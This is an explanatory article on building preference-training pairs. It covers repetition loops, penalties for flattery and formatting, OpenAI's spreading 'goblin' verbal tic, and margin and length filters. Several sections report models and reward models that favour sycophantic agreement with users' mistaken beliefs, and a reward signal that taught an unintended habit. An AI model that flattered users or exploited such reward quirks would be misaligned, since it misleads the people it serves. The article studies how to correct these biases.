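*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used looping answers as rejected examples to train models that transcribe scanned documents in Brazilian Portuguese. These models may start copying a table or a contents page and never stop, which also slows down the system for other users. The researchers estimated that replacing the looping requests in three data sets with ones of average duration would have cut total processing time by 4%, 10% and 42%.

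Cardoso and colleagues had five candidate transcriptions of each page, one from each of four fine-tuned models plus the reference. A large vision-language model scored the candidates for completeness, accuracy, formatting and file structure. Wherever possible, the researchers used transcriptions that got stuck in a loop as rejected answers, provided they weren't the chosen answer in another pair. They then ran DPO on about 49,000 pairs.

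The test set had 496 pages. A transcription counted as a failure only if it reached the token limit and contained repeated passages. The table converts the published failure rates into numbers of pages. The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the text matches the correct transcription.

| Model | Failures before DPO | Failures after DPO | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
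| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 2 or 3 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80 | 20 | 0.640 | 0.654 |

(The paper gives two different rates for olmOCR after DPO.)

Failures fell for all five models. Gemma's drop from 80 pages to 20 is unlikely to be chance, though a drop from 8 to 5 could easily be. Quality hardly changed for most models, but it fell by 0.026 for the smaller Qwen model.

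These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the looping examples, because Cardoso and colleagues didn't train a model on similar pairs without loops. DPO on ordinary pairs might also have reduced looping. The Nanonets model's improvement was fragile too. When they compressed its weights to 4 bits to make it cheaper to run, its failure rate rose from 0.2% to 11.1%.

### More loops despite a filter

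Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, also barred looping outputs from being chosen, but their models ended up repeating themselves far more than before. They train a model, called an inverter, to reconstruct a short text from the internal state that the text produced in another language model. The inverter samples eight candidate reconstructions for each text. Another language model then answers questions about the original text using only a candidate, and the quality of its answers largely determines that candidate's score.

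The filter flags a candidate if it contains at least eight four-word sequences and at least half of them are repeats. A flagged candidate can't be the chosen answer, but it can be the rejected one if it has the lowest score. The table shows the share of test outputs that met the same criterion.

| Inverter | Source of the internal state | Before DPO | After one round | After four or five rounds |
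|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 10.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.3% | 30.1% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.5% | 2.0% | 30.3% |

The reconstructions also became more informative. The Llama inverter's overall score for questions answered from its text rose from 0.458 to 0.608 over four rounds.

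Part of the explanation may be that loops were rare at first. If 0.6% of the Llama inverter's candidates looped, and the loops were spread evenly across texts, only about 5% of texts would have had a loop among their eight candidates, so the first round had few loops to reject. But at 16.3%, about three quarters of texts would have had one, and repetition still increased in later rounds.

The scoring probably mattered more. A reconstruction that states the right fact five times still lets the second model answer the question, so it may well score higher than a fluent reconstruction with the wrong fact. The fluent one then becomes the rejected answer. The filter also allows chosen answers in which just under half the sequences are repeats.

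A test with Qwen3-4B reconstructing text from its own internal states supports this explanation. DPO with the standard score raised repetition from 0.8% to 4.6%, while repetition was 0.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on only the chosen answers, so the chosen answers alone didn't cause the increase. When Zhao and colleagues instead scored candidates by their similarity to the original text, DPO with the same filter reduced repetition to zero but didn't make the reconstructions more informative.

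Zhao and colleagues consider some repetition tolerable if the output keeps the information. But the Llama inverter recovered fewer factual details from Wikipedia texts after DPO, and looping outputs accounted for about 70% of the drop.

### Always rejecting the loop

Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops, used a stricter rule when training a reasoning model with 1.2 billion parameters. *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, its January 2026 announcement, describes the training. For each prompt, the developers sampled five answers with some randomness and added a sixth by greedy decoding, which is probably the most likely to loop.

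A language model scored the six candidates, and the highest scorer became the chosen answer. The lowest scorer became the rejected answer unless a candidate looped, in which case the looping candidate was rejected regardless of its score. Liquid AI doesn't explain what happened when a looping answer scored highest.

The company measured the share of looping answers after each stage of training:

| Training stage | Answers that looped |
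|---|---:|
| Midtraining (further pretraining that included reasoning examples) | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.98% |
| DPO | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

Looping fell by 71% during the DPO stage. The last drop came during the reinforcement learning stage and had a different cause, an explicit penalty on repeated n-grams.

This is a much better result than Zhao and colleagues got, and the difference in rules may explain some of it. The model also looped far more often to begin with, so DPO had many more loops to train on. At a rate of 15%, up to 62% of prompts would have had at least one loop among six candidates, or fewer if loops were concentrated on hard prompts.

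As with *DharmaOCR*, there was no comparison with ordinary pairs. The announcement also leaves out the loop test and the number of prompts behind these rates. In the model card, Liquid AI still recommends a mild repetition penalty for running the finished model, which makes tokens that have already appeared slightly less probable. The company presumably doesn't think training has solved the problem completely.

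### Correcting only the token that starts the loop

Rejecting a whole answer is an imprecise way to discourage a loop. Once a model is looping, it gives each repeated token a probability close to 1. Training on a token changes its logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The logit of a token with p = 0.99 therefore changes one fiftieth as much as that of a token with p = 0.5. Much of the penalty falls on the text before the loop took hold, which may have been good reasoning.

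Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, introduces Antidoom, a more targeted method. The developers generate answers to prompts that tend to cause loops, then search for any section that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters. The first token of the first repeat becomes the rejected token. The chosen tokens are up to 20 likely alternatives from the model's predictions at that point.

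For example, a model might finish a paragraph of algebra, write "Wait", and begin the same paragraph again. The text before "Wait" becomes the prompt, "Wait" becomes the rejected token, and words such as "Since" or "Therefore" might be among the chosen tokens. Each training example compares different next tokens after the same text, so the two sides can't differ in length, tone or formatting.

These examples need no reward model because the loop test supplies the label. But the label is less informative than in an ordinary preference pair, because the test only checks that "Wait" led to a loop, not whether "Therefore" leads to a correct answer.

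In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, the tokens that most often started loops were "the" (11.4% of cases), "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But". A model needs these words to reason well, so Liquid AI limits how much they dominate the training set, and the loss keeps the rest of the vocabulary close to the original model. Using several chosen tokens also reduces the risk of replacing one overused word with another.

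The share of looping answers fell from 10.2% to 1.4% for the early LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% for Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding. Benchmark scores improved for both models. Liquid AI attributes the LFM2.5 improvement entirely to reduced looping. This is plausible, since the training examples teach no new maths or programming. However, the company tested its own method and doesn't report a control, such as the same training on randomly selected tokens.

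Liquid AI stopped Antidoom training when the chosen tokens beat the rejected ones in 35% of the examples, because longer training tended to make the model worse and often created new loops. Even a successful round can expose other tokens that start loops elsewhere, so the company sometimes runs several rounds.

### When repetition is correct

Good answers can also contain repetition. Programs reuse the same lines with different variable names, tables repeat their separators, and a proof by cases may repeat the same steps for each case. A song with 120 words of verses and a 40-word refrain sung four times has a repeat share of about 40% for four-word sequences. It would pass the 50% filter, but a penalty of 2 points times the repeat share would lower its score by 0.8 points, enough to rank it below a worse song without a refrain.

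A penalty on repetition can also penalize length. Suppose two answers have 200 and 1,000 tokens, and 2% of the n-grams in each are repeats. If the penalty subtracts 0.05 points per repeat, the short answer loses about 0.2 points and the long one about 1 point, although they are equally repetitive. Basing the penalty on the share of repeats instead of the count removes this difference. But the share also tends to rise with length, because a longer answer has more chances to reuse the same names and phrases. If the developer has already applied a length penalty, the repetition penalty can therefore penalize long answers, such as long programs, a second time for their length.

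Loops can distort a fitted length correction as well. Looping answers are usually very long, so if the reward model gives them low scores, the correction adds points to all long answers, including the looping ones. Developers can avoid this by removing looping answers before estimating the effect of length.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the developer does with flagged answers. A penalty lowers a good answer's score, and discarding the answer wastes it. Always using a flagged answer as the rejected one in a preference pair is worse, because DPO then trains the policy away from it, even if it was the best program or table among the candidates. A developer who does this needs a loop test with fewer false alarms than one who only discards flagged answers.

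Little evidence exists on how often false alarms happen. Liquid AI reports that its thresholds help to avoid them but gives no error rate. Pipis and colleagues also checked other thresholds, and the results support their comparisons between models but don't show how many flagged answers were actually broken. The token limit used by Cardoso and colleagues is a sensible safeguard because a correct table normally ends before reaching it, but it misses any loop that stops earlier. None of these researchers report a false-alarm rate for code, tables, lyrics or proofs. Measuring this rate would require people to check a sample of the flagged answers. The researchers also didn't compare penalties, discarding and forced rejection on the same candidates.

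## Penalties for flattery, formatting and verbal habits

Flattery, heavy formatting and overused words do less damage than a loop, but they are harder to define. Developers can still correct for them as they do for length, provided they have a detector, meaning any procedure that takes an answer and returns a number for how much of a trait it contains. They subtract a weighted sum of these numbers from the reward model's score:

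adjusted score = r − λ₁t₁ − λ₂t₂ − …

Each t is one detector's output, such as 1 if the answer opens with praise and 0 if it doesn't, or the number of bold phrases. Each λ is the penalty strength for the corresponding trait. The length penalty is the simplest case, with the token count as the only trait.

Small penalties can add up. Suppose the five candidates from earlier have the traits below, and the developer subtracts 0.5 points for opening with praise and 0.05 for each bold phrase.

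| Candidate | Score | Opens with praise | Bold phrases | Praise penalty only | Bold penalty only | Both |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2.0 | no | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.3 | yes | 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| C | 2.9 | yes | 10 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| D | 1.1 | no | 4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.6 | no | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

C stays the chosen answer under either penalty alone, but A replaces it when both apply. A developer who tested the penalties one at a time would have missed this change.

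### How detectors go wrong

Counting is the easiest way to detect a trait. Shinoda and colleagues measure bold text by counting the double asterisks that mark it in Markdown, a common formatting notation. They also count exclamation marks and the blank lines between paragraphs. Anyone can check these counts, but they ignore context. In the programming language Python, two asterisks mean "to the power of" and an exclamation mark before an equals sign means "not equal", so penalties based on these counts would lower the scores of ordinary code. Word lists also ignore context, and they miss traits expressed in words that aren't listed. For example, a list containing "Great question!" misses flattery such as "Few people would have thought to ask that".

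A classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, can catch flattery in wording that nobody listed. It can also learn to detect the wrong trait. If most of the flattering examples were cheerful, it may flag cheerful answers that don't flatter the user. Even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms when the trait is rare. Suppose 5% of candidates flatter the user, and the classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. Slightly more than half of the flagged answers would not be flattering.

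A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, fitted so that the total is high when a trait is present. Probes can detect a trait even when the wording differs from the examples used to build them. Fein and colleagues built their hedging direction from a single phrase, then removed it from reward models scoring the varied answers in RewardBench 2. The preferred answer changed in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10, and gave the newly preferred answers an average of 3.29, against 2.40 for the ones they replaced. The difference is modest, but searching for the original phrase would probably have found very few of these answers.

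Probes can also remove useful information, and the strength that works best for one reward model can harm another. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers. A good reward model should favour high confidence on the questions it gets right and low confidence on the others. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between favoured confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 when they removed the confidence directions completely (full strength), and fell to 0.01 at one and a half times that strength. For the AllenAI model, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at half strength and fell to 0.10 at full strength.

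The most flexible detector is a language model that grades answers against a written rubric. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public description of how the model should behave, into 329 criteria. Each has a definition, a scale and instructions for the grader. Excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback get separate scores, so penalising one doesn't automatically reward the other. The instructions also cover what to do when a criterion doesn't apply, since a factual answer shouldn't lose points for failing to criticise anything.

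Rubrics can cover traits that word counts can't capture, but grading with them costs much more, and the same answer may get different grades on different passes. Gaebler and colleagues used only 89 of their criteria in the experiments, partly to reduce this cost. A rubric also doesn't directly control behaviour it leaves out.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates makes a detector's misses matter more. Suppose 8 of 16 candidates flatter the user, the reward model gives flattery a large bonus, and the detector misses 10% of flattering answers. If the misses are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one flattering answer escapes the penalty. That answer keeps its bonus while the detected ones lose theirs, so it may well be chosen. Training on it teaches the policy the kind of flattery that the detector misses.

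### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that began in a reward signal and reached several generations of released models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

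The habit was much more obvious in GPT-5.4 and was concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt specified a playful mentor who undercuts pretension and enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the habit had come from a trend on the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

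With help from Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI then compared the scores of outputs generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been around 50%.

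Comparing outputs for the same task doesn't prove that the word "goblin" itself raised the score. Answers with goblins in them were probably more playful in other ways too, and this reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. Scoring the same answer with and without the goblin would show whether the word had an effect. The distinction hardly matters for training, because the policy learns the word from high-scoring answers either way.

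The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As creature words became more common in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it, even though the reward applied only to samples with the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to transfer, followed by a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain the habit, so the model produces it more often. The model's outputs then go into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the habit more common still. Reusing such outputs as preference data can spread it in the same way.

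A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Somebody has to read the words in context to tell tics from legitimate uses. A penalty on only the two original words would have missed the other creatures, and a penalty on every animal would have lowered the scores of good answers about frogs.

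OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured words for creatures such as goblins, and filtered out training data containing those words. Removing the signal is cleaner than subtracting a penalty for each word because it doesn't require a complete list of the words. But it is only possible when the faulty signal is separate from the rest of the reward, so a developer with one general reward model can't do it.

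The correction came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to suppress them in Codex with an instruction in the prompt. OpenAI gives no results for a model trained entirely after the fix, so it isn't clear how well the combination worked or how many legitimate mentions of goblins the filter removed.

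### Why a fixed penalty on agreement fails

A creature word is the same word whether or not the user is right, but an answer should agree with the user only when the user is right. The best answer agrees with a user who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but not with one who says Sydney.

The basic sycophancy penalty subtracts a multiple of an agreement detector's output from the score. According to Shapira and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) detected agreement with a linear probe and subtracted its signal from the reward, which made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

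The leads below are invented to illustrate the difficulty. Each lead is the score of an answer that agrees with the user minus the score of one that doesn't, so a positive lead means the agreeing answer scored higher.

| Prompt | Agreeing answer's lead | After a penalty of 1 | After a penalty of 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User wrong, easy question | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| User wrong, hard question | 2.2 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
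| User right, easy question | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| User right, hard question | 1.4 | 0.4 | −1.1 |

With the weaker penalty, a wrong answer still scores highest on the second prompt. The stronger penalty fixes that but makes a correct answer lose on the fourth. No single λ gets all four prompts right, because it would have to be both above 2.2 and below 1.4. A single λ would work if agreement earned the same bonus on every prompt and the reward model otherwise always scored the correct answer higher, but neither condition is likely to hold.

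Penalising agreement with the user causes the most trouble on hard questions. When a reward model can't reliably identify the correct answer, it may favour answers that match the user's opinion. That is sometimes reasonable, since people are often right about their own work or the town they live in, and the penalty then removes one of the few useful signals available.

### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

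Shapira and colleagues apply their penalty only to prompts on which the user is wrong, so that it does not penalise correct agreement. They also ask how large the penalty must be if the aim is only to stop training from increasing how often the policy agrees with false beliefs.

The answer follows from the formula for the best possible policy, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β). For a given prompt, let M₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and M₀ the average over its correcting answers. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by M₁ / M₀. Subtracting λ from the score of every agreeing answer multiplies M₁ by e^(−λ/β). The odds stay where they were if this brings M₁ down to M₀, which gives

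λ = β · ln(M₁ / M₀)

or zero if the result is negative. (The paper defines β the other way up, so its formula looks slightly different.)

Suppose agreeing answers score 1 or 3 with equal probability, and correcting answers always score 2. Both averages are 2, so comparing them would not reveal the need for a penalty. With β = 1, M₁ is 11.4 and M₀ is 7.4, so a policy that agreed 30% of the time before training would agree 40% of the time afterwards. A penalty of 0.43 points would prevent the increase. With β = 0.1, which lets the policy move much further from its starting point, the policy would almost always agree, and the penalty would have to be 0.93. The right λ therefore depends on how hard the developer optimises, because stronger optimisation gives more weight to the few highest-scoring answers.

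Training with the penalty produces the policy closest to the one that uncorrected training would have produced, among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting policy. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The penalty changes the balance between answers that agree with the false belief and answers that correct it, but not the relative probabilities within each group, so a clear correction keeps its advantage over a confusing one.

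Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief, because calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts. The single penalty keeps agreement from rising on average, though agreement may still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

The penalty's weakness is that the developer needs a list, in advance, of prompts on which the user is wrong. For factual questions with a known answer, a developer who has that list could label the correct answer "chosen" without using a penalty. Such a list is hard to make for questions like whether a business plan is sound, where a sycophancy correction would be most useful. The penalty also needs a reliable agreement detector, but users often imply their opinions through the way they frame a question. Shapira and colleagues warn that a neutral answer is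 hard to distinguish from a mild endorsement, and that optimising against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors.

They haven't trained a policy with the correction, so nobody has shown that it preserves the other benefits of preference training better than a cruder penalty. The formula also assumes that reinforcement learning reaches its theoretical optimum. Pairing the best candidate with the worst and running DPO is a different procedure, and the same λ might be too weak or too strong for it. Even if the correction works as intended, the policy remains as sycophantic as it was before preference training.

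### Removing agreement from the reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried their projection on sycophancy, removing the direction that separates answers naming the option the user suggested from answers naming another option. They tested five reward models on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 tests.

In 17 of the 20 tests, the correction made the reward model less likely to follow a wrong suggestion on questions it had originally answered correctly. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the rate fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. In 18 of the 20 tests, the correction also made the model less likely to follow a correct suggestion on questions it had originally got wrong, so it usually reduced helpful agreement along with the harmful kind.

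The AllenAI model had some of the worst results.

| Question set | Caves to a wrong suggestion: before | After | Helped by a correct suggestion: before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K-MC (maths) | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| PlausibleQA (general knowledge) | 26.5% | 23.2% | 70.1% | 27.5% |
| BigBench (mixed reasoning) | 55.4% | 52.4% | 78.0% | 19.6% |

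After the projection, correct suggestions from users were nearly useless on maths, leaving the model's accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the projection had made the model agree with users more, these suggestions should have helped at least as much as before. The projection may have damaged the model's ability to recognise a correct solution, in which case much of the "caving" would be ordinary error.

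A further test by Fein and colleagues suggests why no single direction works. They trained a linear classifier on the reward models' internal states to separate agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with correct ones. Its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for telling verbose answers from concise ones. A linear classifier can detect agreement, but it is much worse at detecting whether the suggestion was correct.

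### A sycophancy weight with the wrong sign

Gaebler and colleagues' rubric comes closer to measuring undeserved agreement. To detect sycophancy, the grader compares an answer with fresh answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the substance has changed. If a model calls a poem excellent after the user says they love it, but mediocre when the user gives no opinion, the first answer was sycophantic. If it calls the poem excellent both times, the agreement was probably sincere.

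Developers can use this method without knowing whether the poem is good, but they need extra answers for every prompt, and two answers can differ by chance. The method also misses flattery that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as calling every poem excellent.

Gaebler and colleagues turned the criteria into a reward by estimating a weight for each one. They used three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model generated candidate answers, graded them on the rubric and ranked them according to the constitution. The researchers then fitted weights to predict each model's rankings from its grades.

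Gemma's weight on sycophancy was positive, so sycophantic answers gained points even though the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma may have preferred sycophantic answers, or the weight may have picked up a pleasant quality that tends to accompany sycophancy and that no criterion measured. Gemma also did both the grading and the ranking, so its mistakes in one may have influenced the other.

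An ordinary reward model could contain the same incentive without anyone noticing. In a weighted sum, the incentive is a single weight with the wrong sign, which the researchers could change by hand. They tried increasingly strong penalties, selected the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, and fine-tuned the models on the selected answers. The training used no rejected answers, so it was not DPO.

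Gaebler and colleagues tested the trained models by asking them to rate the same text from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The training prompts used poems and mathematical solutions. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings for all three models, including for written arguments, which the training had left out. At the highest strengths, the difference was smaller than for any existing model in the comparison, though it didn't disappear. The researchers attribute part of the remainder to grading errors, because even a huge penalty will favour a sycophantic answer if the grader mistakenly scores it as less sycophantic. They suggest averaging several grades per answer.

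This is better evidence than a test on the reward model alone, because the trained policies changed and the effect carried over to new material. But the test, like the detector, would miss a model that gave every text a 4, because its two ratings would not differ. The rubric's separate criterion for excessively soft feedback might prevent this, but the difference in ratings can't show whether it did.

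Setting a weight by hand only fixes an error that somebody has noticed. As a more general safeguard, Gaebler and colleagues also refitted the weights so that desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. The rankings still determined how much each criterion mattered, but sycophancy could no longer raise a score. The results were similar.

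### Bold text, lists and stock phrases

Formatting is easier to correct than sycophancy in one respect, since a developer can add or remove it without changing the words of the answer. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used this in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* to test how quickly a reward model learns to favour formatting. They started with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and added false pairs in which a formatted answer was labelled as better than an identical plain one. Roughly 500 of these pairs used bold (0.7% of the training set) and roughly 1,000 used lists (1.4%). A standard reward model trained on this data scored the bold version higher than the plain one 89.0% of the time, and the list version higher 92.5% of the time.

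Their correction works during reward model training. A small classifier uses the difference between the model's internal states for the two answers to predict which one has the trait. The reward model is trained both to predict the human preference and to make the classifier fail. Unlike a penalty on the finished score, this can remove a nonlinear preference, but it requires training a new reward model. With the correction, the bold version won 51.2% of the time, so a preference pair that differed mainly in bold type would have had a nearly even chance of getting either label. Without it, the bold answer would nearly always have been labeled "chosen".

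The same method also worked on a stock phrase. Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to some of the answers in a preference data set. In the most contaminated version, the phrase appeared in 80% of pairs, and in 70% of those it was in the chosen answer. They then tested the reward models on comparisons in which only the worse answer had the phrase. The standard model's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 79.7%, while the corrected model's fell from 87.2% to 86.2%. When the phrase had mostly appeared in rejected answers, the standard model learned to penalize it, so adding it to the worse answer made that answer easier to reject.

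What Li and colleagues call a sycophancy test measures the response to a fixed four-word phrase, which can appear in truthful answers and be missing from answers that endorse a user's mistake. The good result here doesn't conflict with the poor one for the projection, because the presence of the phrase doesn't depend on whether the user is right.

Penalising formatting after training can also change which answer is chosen. In the example of the two explanations of autumn leaves, Shinoda and colleagues made the correct one win by holding style-related neurons at typical values. Their benchmark results are weaker. FsfairX, the reward model in that example, was right 90.8% of the time when the better answer had more exclamation marks and 71.1% of the time when it had fewer. The second figure is consistent with 69 correct choices out of 97. Holding the neurons constant raised the number correct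 to 70, and an ordinary length penalty, which ignores exclamation marks, raised it to 75.

Long answers tend to contain more exclamation marks, which probably explains why the length penalty did better. Because of this overlap, a developer who has already corrected for length should measure the remaining preference for other traits before penalising them too. The neuron method made FsfairX slightly less accurate when the better answer had fewer paragraph breaks. When the better answer had less bold text, the reported accuracies are all 66.67% or 100%, which suggests that the test contained as few as three comparisons.

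An even split between bold and plain versions is the right target only if readers have no preference between them. Readers do seem to care about lists, since the people tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues liked them about as much as the reward models did. The best format also depends on the request. Numbered steps are useful in a recipe but not in a condolence letter, and a fixed penalty per list item would be the same for both.

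## Choosing, discarding and rewriting pairs

Developers can also leave the scores alone and change the pairs. They can discard a pair, choose a different one from the same candidates, or rewrite one of the answers. These methods don't require a penalty strength, but most need a threshold, which can be just as hard to set.

### Ties and narrow wins

DPO ignores the size of the reward gap, so a pair with a nearly random label counts as much as one with an obvious winner. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person would prefer the rejected answer 45% of the time when the gap is 0.2 points, and 12% of the time when it is 2 points. Dropping pairs with small gaps therefore removes many wrong labels.

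Wang and colleagues dropped only exact ties when they turned human ratings into preference pairs, which left 7,221 of about 10,100 training pairs. Liu and colleagues required a wider margin for LLM-jp-4. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to rate four answers for each prompt. They kept a pair only if the best and worst answers differed by at least 2 points out of 10 for helpfulness, or 1 point out of 5 for safety. Whole-number ratings often tie, so they picked the chosen answer at random from the top scorers and up to two rejected answers from the bottom scorers.

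A margin filter also changes which prompts remain. Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and the policy writes a good one with probability p. Four samples contain at least one of each with probability

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance that four answers include both a correct and an incorrect one is 88% when p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.9 and 4% when p is 0.99. Training therefore concentrates on prompts that the policy gets right only some of the time. LLM-jp-4's data contain fewer pairs from answers with longer reasoning, perhaps because more reasoning made the four answers more consistently correct. For the smaller model, one maths source supplied 5,000 pairs at low reasoning effort, 5,000 at medium and only 874 at high. But Liu and colleagues also dropped responses longer than about 65,000 tokens, which would mostly affect high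 effort, and the round numbers suggest a cap on the low- and medium-effort pairs.

Wide margins don't protect against a biased scorer. In the normal example used for the length penalty, where score gaps and length gaps have a correlation of 0.4, the higher-scoring answer is 40 tokens longer, on average, for each point of its lead. A margin filter then has these effects:

| Smallest gap kept | Pairs kept | Pairs with a longer chosen answer | Average extra length of chosen answer |
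|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 100% | 63% | 32 tokens |
| 1 point | 32% | 74% | 61 tokens |
| 2 points | 5% | 85% | 95 tokens |

Keeping only pairs with wide score margins makes the labels more reliable, because these pairs tend to differ more in quality. But it also triples the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers. The filter keeps the pairs in which the length bias is largest, since that bias helped create the wide margins. Developers can avoid this by correcting the scores before filtering. With the neutral penalty of 0.004 points per token, the chosen answers would be no longer than the rejected ones on average, whatever the margin.

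### A minimum standard for the chosen answer

If all four answers are bad, labelling the best one "chosen" still trains the policy towards a bad answer. Liu and colleagues therefore required the chosen answer to score above 6 for helpfulness or above 3 for safety. This minimum works because their judge rates on a fixed scale, unlike a Bradley-Terry model.

Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, use a more detailed standard to score models' answers to questions about images. For each image and question, language models write a checklist of essential and additional criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. A judge model gives an answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the weighted sum is the answer's score.

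A chosen answer must get full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one partial credit. A rejected answer must fail at least one essential criterion or get only partial credit on two. The two scores must also differ by a minimum margin. For each prompt, Yu and colleagues keep the four qualifying pairs with the widest margins, and they use no answer more than twice.

The requirement for the rejected answer is a useful safeguard against style biases, because two answers that both meet the essential criteria can't form a pair, however much they differ in tone or formatting. Length is less well controlled, because an answer can earn points for additional facts, and keeping the pairs with the widest margins favours answers that include many of them. The score is also a sum rather than an average, so a fixed margin is easier to reach on a long checklist than on a short one.

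Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on pairs selected this way and compared it with one trained on pairs selected by outcome, a coarser signal such as whether the final answer is correct.

| Test | Before training | Outcome-based pairs | Checklist-based pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI2D (diagrams) | 84.10 | 78.53 | 85.95 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 82.32 | 75.48 | 83.02 |
| M3CoT (reasoning with images) | 77.00 | 73.45 | 79.11 |
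| Average | 81.14 | 75.82 | 82.69 |

Most of the 7-point difference between the two methods comes from the harm done by the outcome-based pairs. A model can reach the right answer after misreading a chart, and training on that answer also reinforces the misreading. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the scoring and the selection rules together, so the minimum standard may have contributed little. On a broader in-house benchmark, the checklist-based method raised the score from 59.48 to 61.01.

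### Capping the length ratio

To limit length bias, Liu and colleagues exclude pairs in which one response has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. The rule seems to cover both helpfulness and safety data, because they state it after the thresholds for both and don't restrict it to either.

It is less clear whether the length ratio includes reasoning tokens. LLM-jp-4 writes out its reasoning before the final answer, and the stated purpose of the cap is to limit bias from differences in final answer length. But DPO trains on the whole response, including the reasoning. If the ratio covers only the final answers, a chosen response could still contain much longer reasoning than the rejected one.

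In the example with five candidates, the cap removes C over E, which has a ratio of 4.7. Two of the ten possible pairs pass: A over E, with a ratio of 1.1, and C over D, with a ratio of 1.4. C over D has the wider reward gap, at 1.8 points, and keeps the highest scorer as the chosen answer. Adding a minimum margin of 2 points would leave no pairs, because only C over E has a gap that wide.

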